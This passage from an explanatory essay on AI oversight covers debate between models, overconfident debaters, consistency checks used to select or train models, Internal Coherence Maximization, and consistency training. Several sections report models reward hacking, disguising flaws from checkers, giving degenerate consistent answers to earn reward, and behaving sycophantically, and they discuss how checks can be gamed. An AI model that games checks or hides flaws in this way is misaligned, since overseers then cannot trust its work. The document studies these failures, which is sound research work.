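| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Among people who questioned a single model defending an assigned answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score was only a little better than guessing. When the researchers combined several people's votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

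The paper's title overstates its results, since debate did help some models. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the models probably knew the facts from their training, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did. Models may also have little practice at judging debates. Or debate may work best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to them in ability, and Gemma too far behind. This explanation fits less well with the gains among people, who probably knew the least.

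The researchers also told some models to hold a false belief about the topic. Under these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. The prompt also told the model to answer from the assigned point of view, so these results aren't good evidence that it couldn't correct itself.

### Open questions and overconfident debaters

All of these experiments used questions with known answers because the researchers needed them to measure accuracy. They therefore provide little direct evidence about whether debate would help an overseer judge a policy recommendation. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer.

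In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) measured debaters' confidence on questions without an answer key. They did not measure whether debate led to good verdicts. Ten models took part in 60 debates on six policy motions. After each of three speeches, each model privately gave its probability of winning.

The models' average estimate of their own chance of winning rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. Only one side can win, so the two estimates in a debate should add up to about 100%, but by the end they added up to 167% on average. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with estimates of 75% or higher. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate still rose from 50% to 57.1%. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better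 calibrated.

An overseer therefore shouldn't treat a debater's confidence, or its refusal to concede, as evidence that it is right. Overconfidence would also be a problem for prover-estimator debate, which needs an estimator that can express uncertainty about where an error lies. Training would have to correct the overconfidence, because the estimator loses whenever the prover can identify which of the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low.

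Researchers could use planted defects to test debate on open questions too. They could compare how often a debate and a single critique lead the judge to the planted defect, and how often each convinces the judge of a defect that doesn't exist.

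## Using the checks to train and select models

An overseer can use a check on the hospital memo in three ways. A person can read the passages the check flags, such as the three budget figures, and decide whether they conflict. The overseer can also have a model write several drafts and keep the one that does best on the check. Or the overseer can use the check's result as the reward in training, so that the model learns to write memos that pass.

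A check needs to be more reliable for selecting drafts than for flagging passages to a human reader, and more reliable still for training a model. When a person reads the flagged passages, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, and a missed defect usually leaves the reader no worse off than without the check. When the check picks a draft, nobody corrects its mistakes. In training, the model also adapts to those mistakes, so the recall that researchers measured before training may no longer hold.

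### How many flawed arguments pass

Let b be the share of arguments that are flawed, r the share of flawed arguments that the checker flags, and f the share of sound arguments that it flags by mistake. The share of flawed arguments among those that pass is

b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

| Situation | b | r | f | Flawed arguments among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recall like GPT-5's on FIND | 30% | 64% | 10% | 15% |
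| Writers learn to hide flaws | 30% | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| Writers hide some flaws and remove others | 10% | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| The checker flags flawed and sound arguments equally often | 30% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

In the first row, the check halves the share of flawed arguments. In the second, it is barely better than no check at all.

The pass rate alone doesn't show which of these is happening. Suppose 30 of 100 memos are flawed and the checker catches 19. If training teaches the writer to repair those 19 memos, 11 flawed ones remain, but if the writer learns to disguise their flaws instead, all 30 remain. The checker stops flagging the 19 memos in both cases.

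Planting new defects in the trained writer's memos wouldn't show whether the checks still catch the writer's own defects, because the planted ones wouldn't be disguised. People would have to closely examine a sample of the memos that pass. The Qwen judge that researchers trained on expert ratings of critiques would need the same test before anyone used it as a reward.

### Choosing among drafts

Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts helps only if higher scores go with fewer flaws. Africa and Mani (2026) prove a general version of this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. If the chance of misbehaviour never falls as the score rises, neither picking the top-scoring output nor choosing from more outputs can make misbehaviour rarer, and both may make it more common. If the chance never rises with the score, the reverse holds.

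Suppose half of a model's drafts get a high score, and 20% of these are flawed, compared with 40% of the low-scoring drafts. A random draft has a 30% chance of being flawed, while the highest-scoring of four has a 21% chance. But if the two rates are reversed, perhaps because vague drafts score well, the highest-scoring of four has a 39% chance of being flawed.

An overseer can estimate how the rate of misbehaviour varies with the score by having people examine a few drafts at each score. When Africa and Mani estimated this for several selection methods, the rate mostly varied by less than 10 percentage points between low and high scores. Selecting drafts by such a score would make little difference, however many the overseer generated.

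### Ways to pass without arguing better

The hospital memo could pass a consistency check without becoming a better argument:

- **Vaguer wording.** The memo calls the budget "adequate" instead of giving it as 10 million pounds, so the costs no longer contradict it.
- **Fewer commitments.** The memo leaves out the cost of training. The remaining figures agree, but the hospital still can't afford its plan.
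- **Paraphrase.** The memo rejects hiring because of "salary costs" and enlarging the staff because of "pressure on the pay bill". A check that compares wording may no longer notice that these are one option and one reason.
- **Consistent falsehood.** The memo puts the cost of training at 4 million instead of 5 million. The total is now exactly 10 million, and the contradiction is gone.

Requiring writers to state every cost would prevent vagueness and omission, but they could still invent the figures. A checker needs a document from outside the memo to catch the false training cost. The uniform model in JevBench is an extreme example of a model that makes no commitments.

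### Rewarding agreement alone

The simplest consistency reward is a majority vote. The model answers a question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. This method needs no answer key and can improve accuracy at first.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) shows that continuing such training can make accuracy on new problems collapse. The reward rose suddenly as accuracy fell, because the model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct.

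*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that trained on science problems. One problem asked for the amount of sucrose in a solution, and another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel. The model reached the right answers in its reasoning, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but gave 0 as its final answer to both. It earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed on 0.

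Comparing the final answer with the reasoning would have caught this, since the two contradict each other, but comparing final answers with one another could not have.

Encouraging the model to try a wider range of answers helps only partly. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration which treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. If a wrong answer has a probability of 60% and the right one 30%, such exploration might change these to 45% and 35%. The model still gives the right answer some of the time, but the wrong one wins the vote. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have not yet established when training without labels works.

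### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that labels a whole set of examples as true or false without human labels, then trains a model on those labels. It searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another.

One of their illustrations has four statements:

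1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Hacking unit tests means making a program pass its tests without working properly. There are 16 ways to label these four statements true or false. The example treats statements 1 and 2 as opposites, and likewise 3 and 4, so only four of the labelings are logically consistent. A pretrained model can choose among those four, which logic alone can't settle, because it has learned from human writing that honesty and correct code both fit the idea of harmlessness. This makes "true" for statement 2 easy to predict from "true" for statement 4.

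The score for a set of labels is

U = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of logical inconsistencies),

where α sets the weight of predictability. Trying every set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
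3. If this creates an inconsistency, try the consistent labels for the pair and keep the ones with the best score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2.

The table compares Llama 3 models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on the benchmark's correct labels or, for helpfulness, on human annotators' labels.

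| Task | ICM's labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

People scored only about 60% on the last task, so ICM drew out an ability that human labels would have hidden. The researchers at first found the results suspiciously good, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code and a different model.

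ICM also provided labels for training a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. A reward model was trained on ICM's labels for 5,000 comparisons between replies, then used to train the assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. The scores are ratings from another of Anthropic's reward models, and a high rating doesn't show that a reply was right.

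These results are limited evidence about checking for contradictions. Wen and colleagues used only simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to a question can't both be true. Dropping the rules did little harm on the misconceptions task, but it ruined the results on the helpfulness task, where the search nearly always ended by giving every example the same label. The researchers credit most of ICM's success to mutual predictability and say the rules mainly prevent such empty solutions.

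ICM can also find only ideas the model already has. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. This limit would matter if an overseer cared about something the model doesn't associate with a good memo, such as a local rule on who may read scans.

### Coherence around something other than truth

ICM can recover opinions as well as facts. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used it to predict how different groups of people would answer questions. On a collection of opinions from around the world, a model given ICM's labels as examples scored 71.7%, compared with 71.2% for one given real labels. Labels that were equally accurate but less coherent did worse, which suggests that coherence itself helped. The groups disagree with one another, so coherence must have led to different answers for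 different groups, and those answers can't all be true.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when something in the data stands out more than truth. The method it tests that is closest to ICM has a model label examples, then repeatedly relabel them with its earlier labels in the prompt. The paper doesn't test ICM itself, but *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) had found that this method was similarly accurate and needed much less compute. The other methods include searching a model's internal activity for truth, and training a model on easy questions with known answers in the hope that the skill carries over to hard ones.

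In one test, the model had to say which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. The researchers chose one solution at random and added a character who agreed with it. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most changed by less than 5 points when the chosen solution had extra punctuation instead, and by less than 2 when it had a different verb tense. The researchers think agreement did more damage because it is more prominent to the model.

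They also used political statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, all but one family of methods produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The side a policy argument takes could be similarly prominent, so a check might learn to sort arguments by side while appearing to sort them by quality.

Two further tests resemble an overseer's situation. In one, the methods learned from sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of which were safe, and then had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones. An overseer whose writers are mostly honest would have similarly lopsided data. No method that learned from these sequences put more than 75% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that had learned only from labelled comparisons of numbers reached 87% with a large model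 but 67% with a small one.

In the other test, the researchers mixed maths solutions with claims about what governments ought to do. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the political claims. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths. A share of 50% would mean equal confidence about both. No method without access to the right answers reached 60%, although some were good at the maths. The researchers admit that the mixture was artificial, but many memos combine calculations with judgments about what matters.

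Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use these methods when they have no labels to check the results against.

### Rewarding reasoning that matches the answer

Training on correct answers can also damage reasoning. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on multiple-choice questions from China's judicial examination and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer also rose, from 7% to 31%. For example, the model might reject option B in its reasoning and then choose it.

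CLARity addresses this by adding a reward for consistency. A small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the reasoning and lists the options described there as correct. The model being trained loses a point if the list doesn't match its final answer, or if no option is clearly described as correct. It earns a point for a right answer. Qwen2.5-7B needs no legal knowledge, since it only has to recognise statements such as "option A is correct".

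Before this, a short stage rewards the writer for discussing the options one by one, so that the checker has something to check. CLARity also combines the easiest questions into harder ones during training. The table gives averages over the legal questions and a set of medical questions.

| Training | Right answer | Reasoning matches answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 61.1% | 75.3% | 51.4% |
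| With harder questions only | 61.1% | 82.2% | 55.1% |
| With the two-stage consistency training only | 59.3% | 91.6% | 56.0% |
| Full CLARity | 61.3% | 91.8% | 58.9% |

The answer key still supplied part of the reward, although the paper's subtitle claims that "reasoning consistency alone" can teach experts. Training hardly changed accuracy, but it raised the share of right answers whose reasoning supported them. This is useful because an overseer who reads an explanation needs it to be the one that leads to the answer. Legal and medical experts also rated the reasoning slightly higher, at 3.5 out of 5 for correctness compared with 3.3.

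CLARity also provides evidence that writers can learn to be vague. Without the first stage, responses became much shorter, and more of them discussed the options together instead of one at a time. CLARity suggests that the writer learned to prefer superficial reasoning, and perhaps to conceal complex reasoning, because this reduced the risk of a penalty.

The strength of the checker also mattered. The 7B model caught 94% of the inconsistencies that a much larger model identified, while a 1.5B version caught 40%. Training with the weaker checker produced simpler and worse responses. A checker that only matched fixed phrases cut accuracy by 11.4%, because the writer focused on producing them.

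### Consistency training and misalignment

Africa and Mani tested whether consistency training removes or strengthens bad habits that a model already shows consistently. They trained open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In one kind, the model writes three answers and trains on the one it assigns the highest probability. In another, it revises its own draft and trains on the revision. Two others train it to treat a loaded prompt as it treats a neutral one.

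| Fault | Example | Runs in which the fault became rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Writing code that only works on the known tests | 63% of 175 |
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful advice on many topics after training on risky financial advice | 72% of 160 |
| Spurious correlation | Rating a restaurant by whether a review mentions "ambiance" | 50% of 173 |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6 | 25% of 174 |

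The effects varied widely in size. One method, which makes the model's internal activity similar for neutral and loaded prompts, reduced reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but increased sycophancy by 19.

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is coherent. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, whereas the reward hacks varied greatly. Training a model to agree with itself strengthens whatever it already does reliably, so a model that always recommends the option its client seems to favour would be a poor candidate for this training.

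In a control experiment, models trained on a single answer they had written to each prompt, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs, but sycophancy hardly changed. Training on revised drafts raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. So retraining on a model's own text seems to be enough to weaken fragile faults such as reward hacking, while choosing or refining the text strengthens sycophancy.

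The result also depends on whether the model has already been trained as an assistant. Sycophancy rose by about 20 points in the base versions of Llama but did not rise in the assistant-trained versions. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that consistency training made ordinary assistants less sycophantic and more resistant to several kinds of manipulation, though some variants of the training made one problem worse.

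The two results are compatible. An ordinary assistant usually answers neutral prompts well, so training it to give the same answers to loaded prompts extends that good behaviour to them. Africa and Mani's models, however, were already sycophantic on neutral prompts. An overseer therefore needs to know how a model behaves in the cases that will serve as the standard before using consistency training.

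### Why coherence can improve accuracy

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why training without labels works. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability that a model assigns to the whole set, with each answer predicted from the ones before it. ICM uses a similar measure, but predicts each answer from all the others.

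The most coherent set of answers isn't always made up of the most likely individual answers. In one example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, 35% put mustard on burgers, and 35% put ketchup on fries. Someone who guessed each sauce separately would choose mustard and ketchup, but only 17.5% of people use that combination, so mayonnaise on both is more likely.

Coherence also measures how briefly a set of answers can be described. An ideal code would need log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 1.74 bits for the mayonnaise pair and 2.51 bits for mustard and ketchup. Statisticians have long preferred hypotheses with short descriptions, because a long one may fit the known cases by accident.

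Qiu and colleagues use this to prove a limit on how far accuracy on all questions can differ from accuracy on a random sample of N questions with known answers. With probability 1 − δ, the difference is at most

√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N],

where L is the description length in bits. With 1,000 known answers and 95% confidence, this is 15 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 20 bits to describe, and 32 points for one that takes 100 bits. A more coherent set therefore gives less room for a nasty surprise. But the guarantee starts from accuracy on the known answers, and a set that does badly on those will probably do badly overall however coherent it is.

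ICM has no such sample. According to the theory, the pretrained model takes the sample's place because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing which answers go together. Qiu and colleagues prove that a prior closer to the source of the true answers gives a better worst-case guarantee. They stress that this doesn't make coherence the best method in practice, and they didn't compare it with alternatives.

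Their experiments also show that optimisation can go too far. A small Llama model answered 100 maths problems, then repeatedly revised each answer in light of the others. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, but each run's best round averaged 45.9%. Some of that gap is luck, because the best rounds were picked after the scores were known. The researchers also saw some text become unnatural after many rounds. They suggest stopping early, but as in debate training, it is hard to know when to stop without an answer key.

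### A coherent story can be false

Philosophers raise a similar objection to the view that beliefs are true or justified because they fit together. A good novel is coherent, and so are many conspiracy theories. Two stories can each be consistent and still contradict each other, so coherence can't be enough to make either one true. In the hospital memo, a training cost of either 3 million or 4 million would fit the budget.

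Qiu and colleagues reply that coherence optimisation starts from a pretrained model, so a false story has to fit everything the model has learned, which makes most false stories improbable. They compare this with the moral defence of slavery, which eventually proved incompatible with the idea of universal human rights. They accept that it is an open question whether such pressures are enough to single out the right answers.

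One of their experiments supports the reply. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, as well as wrong solutions that it was told to make convincing. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions than to the honest ones when it read them separately. But the honest solutions raised one another's probability more than the deceptive ones did. The researchers argue from this that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful.

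That goes too far, because GPT-5 was told to mislead but had not been trained against this particular measure. The political statements in Canavan and colleagues' study also show that a set of labels can be consistent with one another but reflect something other than accuracy.

A different reply is that agreement is evidence when it comes from independent sources. Suppose two witnesses independently recall a number. Each is right half the time and otherwise names one of 100 wrong numbers at random. The chance that both are right is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and the chance that both name the same wrong number is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100, or 0.25%. So when they agree, the number is right about 99% of the time.

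If the second witness copied the first, the number is right only half the time. The same is true if the witnesses never met but always make the same mistake, for example because both misread the same sign. If both were guessing at random among 101 numbers, their agreement would be no evidence that the number is right. Agreement can make an answer more credible, but only if the sources are already somewhat reliable and their errors are at least partly independent.

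The claims in one memo come from one writer, who can easily make them agree. Copies of a model share their training, so they can agree because they make the same mistakes. A supplier's quotation, a trial at another hospital and the department's own accounts are much more independent, especially if the writer couldn't alter them. Agreement between the memo and these documents is therefore better evidence that its claims are true than agreement within the memo.

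Training a model to agree with itself also makes its agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Before the small Qwen model was trained on majority votes, repeated agreement on an answer was some reason to believe it. Afterwards, its answers agreed on 0 because training had rewarded agreement. An overseer who trains a writer on one consistency check should keep other evidence, such as a set of documents or a sample of careful human ratings, out of the reward and use it only to test the result.
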